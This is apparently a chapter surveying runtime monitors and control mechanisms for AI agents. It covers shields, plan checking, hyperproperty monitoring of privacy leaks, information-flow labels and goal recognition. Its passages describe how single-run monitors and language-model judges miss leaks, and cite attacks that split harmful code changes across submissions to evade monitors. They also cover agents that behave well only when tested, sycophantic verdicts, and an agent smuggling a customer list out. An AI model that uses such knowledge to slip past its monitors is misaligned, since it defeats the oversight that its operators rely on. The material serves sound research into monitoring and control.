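At every position in the winning region, the agent has an action that stays inside the region, and the environment has no move that leaves it. Otherwise the algorithm would have added that position to the lost ones. So an agent that starts in the winning region can stay there forever.

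A shield is a monitor that permits only actions that keep the run inside the winning region, and the most permissive shield permits all such actions. No correct shield can permit more, since any other action would let the environment force a violation. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) restates the classical result that this most permissive strategy is unique and needs no memory beyond the current position. It can be computed in time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of actions.

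The shield checks one action at a time but still prevents violations that take several steps, because the position includes all the relevant history and the backward computation already accounts for everything relevant that could happen later.

Alshiekh and colleagues give an example in which the past matters. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a water tank. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 liters, and the controller must leave the valve alone for three seconds after each change. Up to 2 liters a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 liter a second flows out.

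Their shield doesn't let the controller open the valve above 93 liters. If the controller opens it at 94, up to 6 liters can flow in before it may close the valve again, which would bring the level to 100. The tank isn't overfull when the valve opens, but the prefix is already doomed. Closing the valve at 3 liters could empty the tank within three seconds, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4. The full game for this small tank has 602 positions.

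### Filtering the options or correcting the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues proposed two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. With two copies of the record, the list would contain only Copy and Wait. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one.

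A post-shield works with an agent that has finished training and doesn't know the shield exists. If the agent is still learning, designers have to decide how to score an action that the shield replaced. They can penalize it or give it the reward that the replacement earned, but the second option gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Penalties don't guarantee that it will stop either, so Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield must stay on after training either way.

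An agent that never experiences the results of its mistakes may come to depend on the shield that blocks them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) found evidence for this in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shields improved performance during training, but in most experiments, the final policies of agents trained with a shield behaved less safely than those of agents trained without one, even when the shield penalized the agent for the actions it blocked.

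Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four kinds of simulation:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit colored regions without hitting walls. In one grid it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, and in the other it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only robots without a shield ever received negative rewards.
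- **A car driving around a block.** The shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.
- ***Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game.** The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. It prevented all violations without changing the score much.
- **The water tank.** Agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

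These experiments showed that a shield need not make an agent worse at its task, but they were easy cases for the method. The researchers gave the grid-world shields a precise model of the environment, and the *Seaquest* shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A shield that allows only actions guaranteed to be safe is useless if the environment can always force a violation. Any car journey carries some risk of a crash, for example, so such a shield would never let the car leave. Probabilistic shields instead calculate the risk of each action and block those whose risk is too high.

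Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. In symbols,

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′),

where the sum is over the possible next states s′, and r(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any way of acting can achieve from s′.

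Suppose a copy of the record fails on 10% of turns. With two copies, Delete has a risk of 10%, because the last copy may fail immediately. If it survives, the agent can Copy and be safe from then on. Copy and Wait have no risk. A shield with a threshold of 5% blocks the deletion, while one with a threshold of 10% allows it.

The second shield would allow such a deletion every time, so the risk can still add up over a run. An agent that makes ten such deletions, restoring the second copy after each, has a 65% chance of losing the record.

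With a fixed threshold, there may also be no action whose risk is low enough. Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield then permits only the least risky action. Könighofer and colleagues mainly use a relative threshold, which permits an action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ the lowest risk of any available action.

If δ is 0.5, the shield permits actions with up to twice the lowest risk. This rule always leaves the agent at least one option, but it allows more added risk as the situation gets worse. The limit is 2% when the safest action has a risk of 1%, and 80% when the safest action has a risk of 40%.

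Könighofer and colleagues also calculate risk only for a limited number of steps ahead, because over an unlimited future the probability of a violation is often 100% whatever the agent does, and errors in the model build up. But a calculation this limited can miss a point of no return. Suppose a car moving at 5 meters per step can reduce its speed by 1 at each step. If it brakes now, it will travel another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 meters before it stops. If the cliff is 9 meters away, the car will go over it on the fourth step even if it brakes now, and a shield that checks only three steps ahead won't detect the danger.

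Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit, TempestPy, lets programmers add probabilistic shields to standard reinforcement learning software. They tested it in MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds where floors can be slippery and other characters can act as opponents.

In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. On a slippery tile, it had a 10% chance of sliding in the direction of the tilt. The researchers used thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with few violations, while the unshielded agent learned to do the task reasonably well but kept falling into the lava. In the other test, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded agent still got caught regularly at the end of training.

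These results are averages over five training runs. MiniGridSafe generates the shield's model automatically from the grid world, so the model is guaranteed to match the world. The tests therefore don't show how well a shield works when somebody has to write the model by hand, a task Pranger and Könighofer describe as a formidable challenge.

### What a shield needs to know

A shield needs a model of the environment to predict what may happen after each action. It also needs a complete rule. The record's shield would let the agent copy the record to a public website, because its rule limits only the number of copies.

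The set of positions must also be small enough to search. It grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a state, and Pranger and Könighofer say that their toolkit is still limited to small state spaces for this reason. Könighofer and colleagues reduce the work by analyzing only the positions the agent could soon reach, and they run this analysis while the agent carries out its last decision. The analysis may not finish in time, so they recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait, which an agent with one copy of the record can't do.

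A shield may not have access to the current state. Cano Córdoba studies shields that receive observations of the environment only after a delay. Such a shield has to compute every state the environment could now be in and permit only the actions that are safe in all of them.

Suppose the record's shield receives the number of copies one turn late. If the last count it received was three and the agent then did a Copy or a Wait, there may now be two or three copies. Delete is safe with three copies but not with two, so the shield has to block Delete. The same is true after any other observation, so a one-turn delay prevents the agent from ever deleting anything.

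Remembering the agent's own actions helps narrow down the possibilities. In one of Cano Córdoba's examples, the agent has two actions, a and b. If the last action was a, then b may now be unsafe, and if it was b, then a may be unsafe. A shield can keep the agent safe if it remembers the last action, but otherwise there is no action it can safely allow.

Designers often simplify a large environment by merging states or assuming that more can happen than really can. This preserves the safety guarantee, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that it may block so many actions that the agent can't find a good way to do its task.

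**Wrong models.** If the environment does something the model rules out, the guarantee no longer applies. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so their construction then moves to a "paradise state", where the shield counts as having won. Suppose there are three copies and two fail at once, which the model rules out. A shield built this way would then permit anything, including deleting the last copy. A careful designer would make it raise an alarm or start again from the observed number of copies.

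A system can also learn the model from experience. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano et al., 2022) presents a shield that updates its model as the agent explores. The paper proves that the shield is safe if the learned model covers everything the real system can do. Early in training the model is incomplete, and the shield treats untried actions as safe so that the agent can explore, which means it can't prevent every first mistake.

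In a car-racing task, the shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behavior by about 77%. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the number of such episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. After training with the shield in that grid world, 73% of the controllers' test runs were free of undesired behavior, compared with 80% after ordinary training. Waga and colleagues think the shield may have generalized too far from past mistakes and blocked some useful exploration.

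### Checking an agent's declared plans

Nobody has a complete model of what an office agent with a web browser and a command line might do. Zhu and Wang narrow the problem by requiring the agent to declare its plans in a structured form. Their system checks these plans and doesn't rely on the agent's explanations.

The user, or a policy service the user trusts, first approves a contract for the whole task. It specifies which sequences of effects are allowed, which states are forbidden, which resources the agent may use, which duties it has and what counts as finishing. The system then works in two stages:

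1. Whenever the agent wants to add a subgoal, replace one or delegate one, it must list every sequence of effects that could follow. The system checks these sequences against the contract before the new subgoal becomes active.
2. Whenever the agent is about to cause an effect outside the system, a second check confirms that the effect belongs to the approved plan and that neither the policy nor any relevant fact has changed since the approval.

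The second check stops an agent from declaring one plan and following another. It also deals with approvals that have gone out of date.

The central condition in the first check uses the current state s, the effects so far t, and the set K of declared continuations. The future is safe if t is allowed and, for every u in K and every prefix v of u,

- the combined sequence tv is allowed, and
- v cannot lead from s to a forbidden state.

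In the software deployment example, one declared continuation of the plan that has no review leads to a forbidden state, so the system rejects that plan before the agent tries to route anyone.

If the system can't reach a definite answer, it blocks the agent. If the policy or a relevant fact has changed, it suspends the task until the agent gets a new approval.

Zhu and Wang proved that, under their assumptions, no effect the system lets through breaks the contract or leads to a forbidden state. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. All protected effects must pass through the system, which must execute exactly what it checked. Its model must cover every outcome that matters, and the declared continuations must cover everything the agent might do under the plan. Checks, updates and effects must happen in a single order, and nothing may change between them. The proof also covers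 only tasks with one user and one contract.

They tested the system on 48 pairs of workflows. Each pair had a harmless version and a version that drifted away from the approved task. The full system completed all 48 harmless versions and stopped all 48 faulty ones, 38 of them before any protected effect had occurred. The table compares it with three simpler controls on the faulty versions:

| Control | Finished without objection | Reached a forbidden state |
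|---|---|---|
| List of allowed actions | 44 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| Check of the final state | 11 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| Check of the full history and declared continuations | 11 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Full system | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The check of the final state detected its 33 violations only after they had happened. The check of history and continuations, which is closest to the condition above, prevented every forbidden state. The 11 workflows it let through had other faults: five used resources outside the task, five relied on outdated approvals, and one combined subgoals without the required evidence.

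Zhu and Wang built these workflows to contain the faults that the system checks for, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the system works as designed. They also wrote the plans in advance. The experiment doesn't show whether a language model could declare its plans accurately, or how often the system would block a model doing ordinary work.

Listing every continuation also limits the size of a plan. The test version accepts at most 256 continuations for each goal. Two independent subplans of six steps each can be interleaved in 12!/(6! × 6!) = 924 ways, so the system would block the combined plan unless the agent specified more of the order in advance.

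### Some safe future or only safe futures

A shield permits an action if the agent will still have some safe way to continue. Zhu and Wang's system permits a plan only if every continuation the agent has declared is safe. We can compare the two on the record with two copies, counting a possible disk failure as part of the outcome of each action:

| Agent's plan | Shield | Check of declared continuations |
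|---|---|---|
| Wait, then Copy | Permits both | Permits the plan |
| Wait, then Wait | Permits the first, but permits the second only if no copy has failed | Rejects the plan |
| Copy, then Delete | Permits the first, but permits the second only if no copy has failed | Rejects the plan |

The shield can be more permissive because it observes the result of the first action before it evaluates the second. But its approval of the first Wait is sound only if it can intervene later. If somebody switches it off after that Wait, the agent may Wait again and lose the record.

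The check of declared continuations rejects "Copy, then Delete" because a copy might fail between the two actions. The agent can get the same result by declaring only the Copy, then proposing the Delete as a new plan if it still has three copies.

Requiring every future to be safe would be far too strict if the test covered everything the agent could do. Könighofer and colleagues mention a shield that blocks an action if any later behavior would make a violation too likely. If that shield allowed no risk, it would block every action in the record game, because an agent that keeps waiting can lose the record from any position. Waga and colleagues compared their shield with an earlier method that counts a state as safe only if the agent would stay safe after every possible action there. In many cases that method found no safe actions, and the agent explored as if it had no shield. Zhu and Wang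 can use a strict test because their agent has narrowed its future to a few declared sequences.

Their test can still approve a plan that leads to a doomed position. If the model treats disk failures as outside events rather than possible outcomes of the agent's actions, deleting one of two copies looks safe. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that an outside event may create a forbidden state, and that their system can then only withdraw its approvals before the next effect.

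A declared plan also ends, while the shield's guarantee covers an unlimited future. A plan to Wait once with two copies leaves at least one, so it passes the check. If the agent then stops, the next failure may destroy the record. Requiring the agent to finish with three copies wouldn't solve this, since they could fail one after another without being replaced.

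## Harms that appear only when runs are compared

Every mechanism described so far checks one run at a time. That is not enough to detect a harm that depends on how the agent would have behaved if some private information had been different.

Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant scheduling a team meeting. It can read its user's whole calendar, and it may tell others when the user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose slots 10 and 11 are both free. In one run, a busy slot elsewhere in the calendar is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11.

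Both offers are for free slots, and neither mentions an interview. But a colleague who knows the assistant's habits could infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview.

### Requirements on sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named requirements of this kind in *Hyperproperties*. A trace property is a set of allowed traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of traces. The traces an agent can produce form a set, so a hyperproperty in effect specifies which agents are acceptable. Any trace property can be rewritten as a hyperproperty, but not every hyperproperty can be rewritten as a trace property. One of their examples is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, which is not a trace property, like the limit on average spending discussed earlier.

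Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, is the best-known hyperproperty in computer security. The version used here requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, whatever their secret inputs. A violation is a pair of runs that have the same public inputs but different public outputs.

A hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation shows in at most k finite prefixes of runs, and neither extending those runs nor adding others can repair it. Ordinary safety properties are the case where k = 1, and this version of noninterference is 2-safety.

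Full noninterference would stop the assistant from revealing even when its user is free. Pandey and colleagues therefore use a weaker requirement. For any two traces t and t′ that the agent can produce:

if public(t) = public(t′) and D(private(t)) = D(private(t′)), then α(output(t)) = α(output(t′)).

D picks out the private information that the assistant may use for the task, here which slots are free. α picks out the parts of the output that matter, such as the offered slots, any reason given and the recipient. The assistant breaks the requirement if two calendars with the same free slots lead to different offers. Someone must choose D and α for each task, which can take a lot of judgment.

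### Why one run is not enough

Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm catches no violation of this requirement. Suppose an agent can produce only one trace, t. This agent complies, because the only run to compare t with is t itself. Flagging t would be a false alarm for this agent, so the monitor can't flag t, whichever agent produces it. Since t could be any trace, the monitor can't flag any trace at all.

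In the example, either offer could have come from a compliant assistant. An assistant that always offers slot 10 when both slots are free complies, and so does one that always offers slot 11.

The proof holds no matter how capable the monitor is or how much of the run it remembers, even if it can read the reason for every busy slot. Remembering the past was enough to enforce the office rule, but it doesn't help here.

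A monitor that accepts some false alarms, however, can catch some leaks from a single run. Suppose the assistant writes in its notes that it is avoiding slot 10 because of the interview. A monitor that reads the notes has good evidence of a leak but not proof, since the assistant might have offered slot 11 anyway. A monitor that must never raise a false alarm therefore can't flag the run.

The theorem also matters only if the other rules leave the assistant a choice. Pandey and colleagues show that checking single runs is enough when those rules determine the output from the public inputs and free slots. For example, the office could require the assistant to always offer the earliest free slot. A monitor could check this from the free slots and the offer, but the assistant could no longer use its judgment about which time would suit people best.

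Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random. An assistant that picks a free slot at random may offer different times in two runs without revealing anything. For such agents, the probability of each offer, given the public inputs and the free slots, should not depend on the hidden reasons. A single offer is not enough to tell whether an agent meets this requirement, and many runs can provide only statistical evidence.

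### Running two copies side by side

Self-composition turns a comparison of two runs into an ordinary safety check. In *Secure information flow by self-composition*, Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011) combine a program with a copy of itself in which every variable has a new name. The original and the copy start with the same public values but may have different secrets. If their public values always agree when both have finished, the program does not leak its secrets through those values.

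Clarkson and Schneider proved a general version: every k-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running in parallel. For the scheduling assistant, the check works like this:

1. Give both copies the same request and the same free slots, but allow the reasons for the busy slots to differ.
2. Run both copies, and treat the pair as one system whose state contains the states of both.
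3. Report a violation if the two offers differ.

The pair of runs now has a bad prefix, although neither run has one by itself. The drawback is that if one copy has 1,000 states, the pair can have a million.

Pandey and colleagues built AL-Synth, a tool that uses a solver to search a model of the agent for the shortest pair of runs in which every action passes its own check but the outputs break the requirement. In the scheduling model, each run needs only three actions: collecting the calendar data, aggregating it and reporting a slot.

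AL-Synth examines a model before anybody uses the agent, whereas a monitor of real sessions has only the runs that happen. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) distinguishes parallel monitoring, in which a fixed number of runs proceed together, from sequential monitoring, in which sessions arrive one after another. A sequential monitor can store earlier sessions and compare each new one with them, but 1,000 sessions make almost 500,000 pairs. Even then, no two sessions may have the same free slots and different reasons. An overseer may have to create such a pair by running the assistant again on an altered calendar.

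A monitor can't check some hyperproperties from observed runs alone. Suppose every run must look, to an outsider, like some run that started without a secret. If no matching run has appeared yet, one may still appear later, so the monitor can never report a violation. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) provides the monitor with a function that constructs every run that could start without a secret. If none of these matches, the monitor can report a violation immediately.

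### Nine judges and an audited agent

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges of the scheduling example. They wrote ten versions, with different slots, reasons and wording, and ran each three times. The judges first saw one action at a time, then both runs together:

| What the judge saw | Times it objected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The two leaking runs, one action at a time | 0 for eight judges, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
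| Two harmless runs offering the same slot, one action at a time | 0 for seven judges, 1 for Kimi-K2.6, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| An action that forwards data to an outsider | 30 for all nine judges |
| The two leaking runs together | 30 for eight judges, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

The forwarding test shows that the judges don't simply approve everything. Kimi-K2.6's three objections probably reflect general caution, because it also objected to a harmless run and never saw the two leaking runs side by side. Llama-4-Maverick's 17 objections show that a judge can have the necessary information and still miss the leak. No test showed the judges pairs of harmless runs, so the 30 out of 30 doesn't measure how often they would raise false alarms about such pairs.

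The researchers also surveyed six guardrails for agents and found that none compares runs. They sorted violations into eight classes and, without running the guardrails, credited each one with everything its published design could detect. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of the eight classes, and the two strongest systems, Fides and SAFEFLOW, covered seven. All six guardrails missed the class that includes the scheduling leak.

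To test whether an agent actually leaks in this way, Pandey and colleagues kept the free slots fixed and changed only the hidden reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, did not leak in any of 80 runs, so its leak rate on this task is below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

Their first analysis found a statistically significant leak. When they read the raw outputs, they saw that the assistant had offered the same slots under both conditions. Their program had counted a word that happened to appear more often under one condition. The result of an audit that compares runs therefore depends heavily on what the auditors count as a difference.

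### How much one run can reveal

The theorem about single runs covers every possible agent, but with a particular agent, leaking and clean runs may look different often enough for a monitor to do better than chance. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) calculates how much better.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of traces from clean runs, and P₁ the distribution from runs with a violation. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of clean runs it approves and the share of violations it blocks. It scores 50% if it guesses, approves everything or blocks everything. Xu's bound is

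balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV(P₀, P₁).

TV, the total-variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of traces. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The proof is short. Let A be the set of traces the monitor approves. It approves a share P₀(A) of clean runs and blocks a share 1 − P₁(A) of violations, so its balanced accuracy is

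½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The difference in the last brackets can't be larger than TV. A monitor reaches the bound by approving exactly the traces that are more likely to be clean.

Suppose a clean scheduling assistant offers slots 10 and 11 equally often, while a leaking one offers slot 11 in 80% of the runs where there is an interview. If the monitor sees only the offer, the total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.3, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 65%. Blocking every offer of slot 11 achieves this, but also blocks half of all clean runs.

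Xu tested how close language models come to the bound. In the tests, an assistant served several customers, and the monitor judged whether a reply contained another customer's data. The tests used 40 kinds of personal information, each with four interchangeable values. Xu drew two values at random and assigned one of them to the customer by coin toss, so a leaked value looked exactly like a correct one and TV was 0. To raise TV, Xu replaced some leaked values with ones of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address.

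An earlier version of the test used handwritten values. Two language models certified that none of the 40 cases could be judged from one run, but the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Correcting this imbalance overturned three of Xu's own findings.

When TV was 0, all nine monitors scored about 50%, which is the best possible. When TV was 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value was of the right kind scored 100%, but the monitors averaged 60.9%. Xu then instructed the monitors to make the same check, and the average for the seven models tested with and without the instruction rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The instruction made no difference when TV was 0, as the bound requires.

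The bound assumes that both distributions are available to the monitor, but in practice they usually aren't. In a control test, every leak contained one particular valid value that never appeared in clean replies. TV was again 1, but the monitors had no information about which value indicated a leak, and they averaged 49.8%.

In a further test with TV at 0, Xu varied what information the monitor had and whether it received a rule for comparing values:

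| Information | Average without the rule | Average with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, after imagining a second run |
| One run and an executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

To get the second run, Xu repeated the request after changing the other customer's data. If the reply changes, it depended on that data. Asking the monitor to predict the second run did not work, because its prediction matched the real value only 1.2% of the time. It usually repeated the value from the first run. When the models could answer that a single run was not enough to tell, they did so only 12.6% of the time.

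Xu also tested for sycophancy, here meaning that an assistant's verdict on a claim follows the opinion of the person asking. When monitors were given a second run in which that person held the opposite opinion, and a rule for comparing the two runs, they averaged 83.9%, below the 90% for the earlier property. Individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. The monitors included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may come closer to the bound, but no model can exceed it.

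### What random variation costs

Two runs of a language model rarely produce the same wording, even when nothing has leaked, so an auditor has to compare distributions over many runs. Xu proved that detecting a difference of ε between two distributions takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε². If an interview raises the chance of offering slot 11 from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs roughly 100 runs under each condition, but roughly 10,000 if the chance rises only to 51%.

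Larger effects take far fewer runs to find. In Xu's tests, the other customer had one of four values, chosen at random for each run, and a leaking assistant stated that value. A leak goes unnoticed only if all k runs use the same value, which has a probability of 4^(1−k), or 1 in 4 for two runs and 1 in 64 for four. Monitors that compared only the stated value had a balanced accuracy of 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four, almost exactly as predicted.

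Comparing only one value misses leaks elsewhere in the reply. Xu added a second detail, which could also leak, to the replies. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks in the second detail, and they flagged 0.9% of clean runs. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the second detail but flagged 75.7% of clean runs.

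Xu's formula for this trade-off shows that it gets worse as replies get longer. Suppose a reply has ten parts, a leak is equally likely to be in any of them, and each part varies harmlessly between runs 10% of the time. A monitor that blocks whenever any of s chosen parts differs has a balanced accuracy of

½ + ½ × (s/10) × 0.9ˢ.

This peaks at about 67%, when s is 9 or 10. With 100 parts instead of ten, it peaks below 52%. An auditor gains more by comparing things that rarely vary by chance, such as an answer's meaning instead of its wording.

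Repeating a run has other problems. An agent that sends emails or makes payments can't simply do everything twice, so the second run needs a simulated environment. Xu also points out that a system that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test.

### Information-flow labels

A monitor can avoid comparing runs by enforcing a stricter rule that it can check in one run. Information-flow control, for example, attaches a label such as "public" or "secret" to each piece of data. Anything the agent produces from the data gets the strictest label among its inputs, and the monitor blocks a message whose label is too strict for its recipient.

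*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents Fides, which applies such labels to language-model agents. Microsoft (2026) added Fides to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Fides prevents secret data from flowing directly into a message, but an outsider who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something from the agent's choices. The scheduling leak is of this kind, since the message contains only a free slot.

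According to the Fides paper, full noninterference would essentially mean blocking every tool that may write to a public place after any tool that may read a secret. This is the office rule, under which the agent never Sends after a Read, so nothing it Sends can depend on the file. The rule guarantees this without comparing runs, but it also blocks the lunch invitation. It would also block every suggestion from an assistant that has to read the calendar before suggesting a time.

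Labels can also cover choices. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plan before the plan runs. If a step is inside a branch or loop that depends on secret data, the step inherits the "secret" label. This would catch a plan that offers slot 11 if there is an interview and slot 10 otherwise. But it would also restrict a plan that checks for an interview and offers slot 10 either way, even though the offer reveals nothing.

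*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested a tracker called NeuroTaint on 40 cases in which untrusted or secret data influenced an agent's choices. NeuroTaint caught 37 and Fides caught 17. All 40 were real flows, so this part of the test couldn't measure false alarms.

Because labels only get stricter, an agent can do less and less as it works, a problem known as label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured it in simulated systems of agents. The loss of usefulness depended heavily on how the agents were connected and how the tools were distributed, but no design prevented it completely.

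There are two main ways to reduce it. One is to remove labels from outputs that a secret did not affect. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected each tool call. In tests on one agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, but 3.9% of episodes lost a label they should have kept. The other way is to keep secret or untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how a second model can handle such text for the planner. Under Fides, the planner can still choose to read the text itself, but its later actions are then more restricted.

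### Comparing with a reference agent

It is hard to decide in advance what an agent may reveal. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) avoids having to do so for attacks that hide instructions in an email or web page, by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys such instructions. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing about the user's data from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent.

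Suppose an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If a hidden instruction makes it send the calendar to an attacker, this doesn't count as a leak, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. Sending the attacker a password reset code would count, because the reference agent would never send the code.

Dongol proved that a monitor reading one run can guarantee this kind of security. To do so, as soon as the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor must permanently take away every tool that a hidden instruction could use. The proof assumes, among other things, that each hidden instruction triggers a single call and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their exact timing. Like the office rule, this monitor can block useful work, such as replying to the email the agent just read.

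The assumption about timing matters because an approver's refusals can leak information. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact text of one reply, and a hidden instruction tells the agent to send private data first. The monitor allows that message only if the data is identical to the approved reply. The attacker receives the same single message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the two match.

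### Withholding the private reasons

Pandey and colleagues point out that the leak can be prevented without a monitor to detect it. If the assistant sees only which slots are free, its offers can't depend on why the others are busy. Two calendars with the same free slots give it the same input, so every offer has the same probability under both, even if the assistant chooses at random.

The assistant may need the reasons for other work, such as telling its user which meetings could move. Secure multi-execution allows this by running a separate copy of the assistant for each level of secrecy. One copy sees only the free slots and writes to outsiders, while another sees the whole calendar and writes only to the user. This requires an extra run, and offers to outsiders can't take private details into account, such as the user's need for time to recover after a difficult interview. The copies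 also must not share notes, or the reasons could reach the first copy and, through it, outsiders.

### Harms split over several sessions

Some harms involve several runs but don't require a comparison between them. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, and anyone with all k can reconstruct it. The system is allowed to reveal some shares, but its runs together must not reveal all k. Each run might reveal only one share and look harmless, even if together they reveal the secret.

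An office can catch this kind of harm by joining the logs of all the runs. In the joined log, the requirement is an ordinary safety property, and a monitor needs only one bit per share to record which shares have been released. The same method works for an agent that reveals an anonymous patient's town in one session and their date of birth in the next. The office has to keep the record between sessions and know which sessions to join.

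A joined log is much less useful for the scheduling leak. A hundred sessions show what the assistant offered in a hundred different weeks, but not what it would have offered in any of them if the reasons had been different. Offers might tend to be later in weeks with interviews, but those weeks may also differ in which slots were free.

Even when a joined log contains all the evidence, a monitor must look for the right patterns to detect the harm. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which an attacker spread a harmful change to a program over several code submissions. Monitors that only received more of the history remained easy to evade. Adding a monitor that tracked links between suspicious submissions cut the evasion rate for gradual attacks from 93% to 47%.

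## Inferring a goal from part of a sequence

A monitor can look for a forbidden order of actions or an exceeded limit only if somebody has specified the order or limit. Suppose the office has no rule about the customer list, and the agent exports the whole list, opens an account with an outside storage service and turns off the upload log. Each step has innocent uses, but together they suggest that the agent is about to take the list out of the company.

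Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, define goal recognition as inferring which of a set of hypothesized goals an agent is pursuing, given a model of the environment and a series of observations. Plan recognition also infers the steps the agent will take to reach that goal. An approver may need only the goal to decide whether to stop a run, but it needs the plan to predict the next step.

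Kautz, who developed a formal theory of plan recognition, distinguishes "intended" recognition, where the observer can assume that the agent arranges its actions to make its intentions clear, from "keyhole" recognition, where the observer can't assume this. An approver looking for harmful goals is in the keyhole setting, and the agent may even be hiding its goal.

### Matching actions to a library of plans

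Early recognizers compared an agent's actions with a library of plans that people had written. Kautz and Allen's *Generalized Plan Recognition* (1986) looked for the smallest set of plans that would account for everything observed. An office might have this library:

- **Newsletter:** export the customer list, write an email, send it.
- **Webinar:** open an outside account, register, attend.
- **Theft:** export the customer list, open an outside account, upload the list.

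Exporting the list fits both the newsletter plan and the theft plan. If the agent then opens an outside account, the theft plan explains both actions, while an innocent explanation needs two plans. The explanation with the fewest plans is therefore theft, even though an office agent may well be working on a newsletter and a webinar in the same morning. The library also contains only the plans that somebody thought of, so if the agent pastes the list into a web form, for example, no plan matches.

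### Comparing the cheapest plans

Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for a low-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The method needs a description of the available actions and their costs, the starting state, a list of possible goals, and the probability P(G) of each goal G before any observations.

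Let O be the observed actions. A plan fits O if it contains those actions in the same order, perhaps with others in between. For each goal, the method goes through these steps:

1. Find c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that fits the observations.
2. Find c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that doesn't fit them.
3. Take the difference, Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O).
4. Turn the difference into a likelihood, P(O | G) = 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)).
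5. Apply Bayes' rule: multiply P(O | G) by P(G), then divide by the sum of these products over all the goals.

The formula in step 4 comes from assuming that the agent follows a plan of cost c with probability proportional to e^(−βc), so a larger β means a stronger preference for lower-cost plans. If fitting the observations neither raises nor lowers the plan's cost, the likelihood is one half.

In one of their examples, an agent on a grid can move only horizontally or vertically, and its first move is up. Three possible goals, L, M and R, are all higher than the start, but only M is directly above it. The agent could have reached L or R in just as few moves by starting sideways, so for those goals Δ is 0 and the likelihood of the upward move is 0.5. Reaching M without first moving up would take two extra moves, one aside and one back, so Δ is −2 and, if β is 1, the likelihood is 0.88. If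 the goals start out equally probable, M now has a probability of 47%, and L and R have 27% each. The upward move begins a shortest path to each of the three goals, so checking only which goals it is consistent with would not distinguish them.

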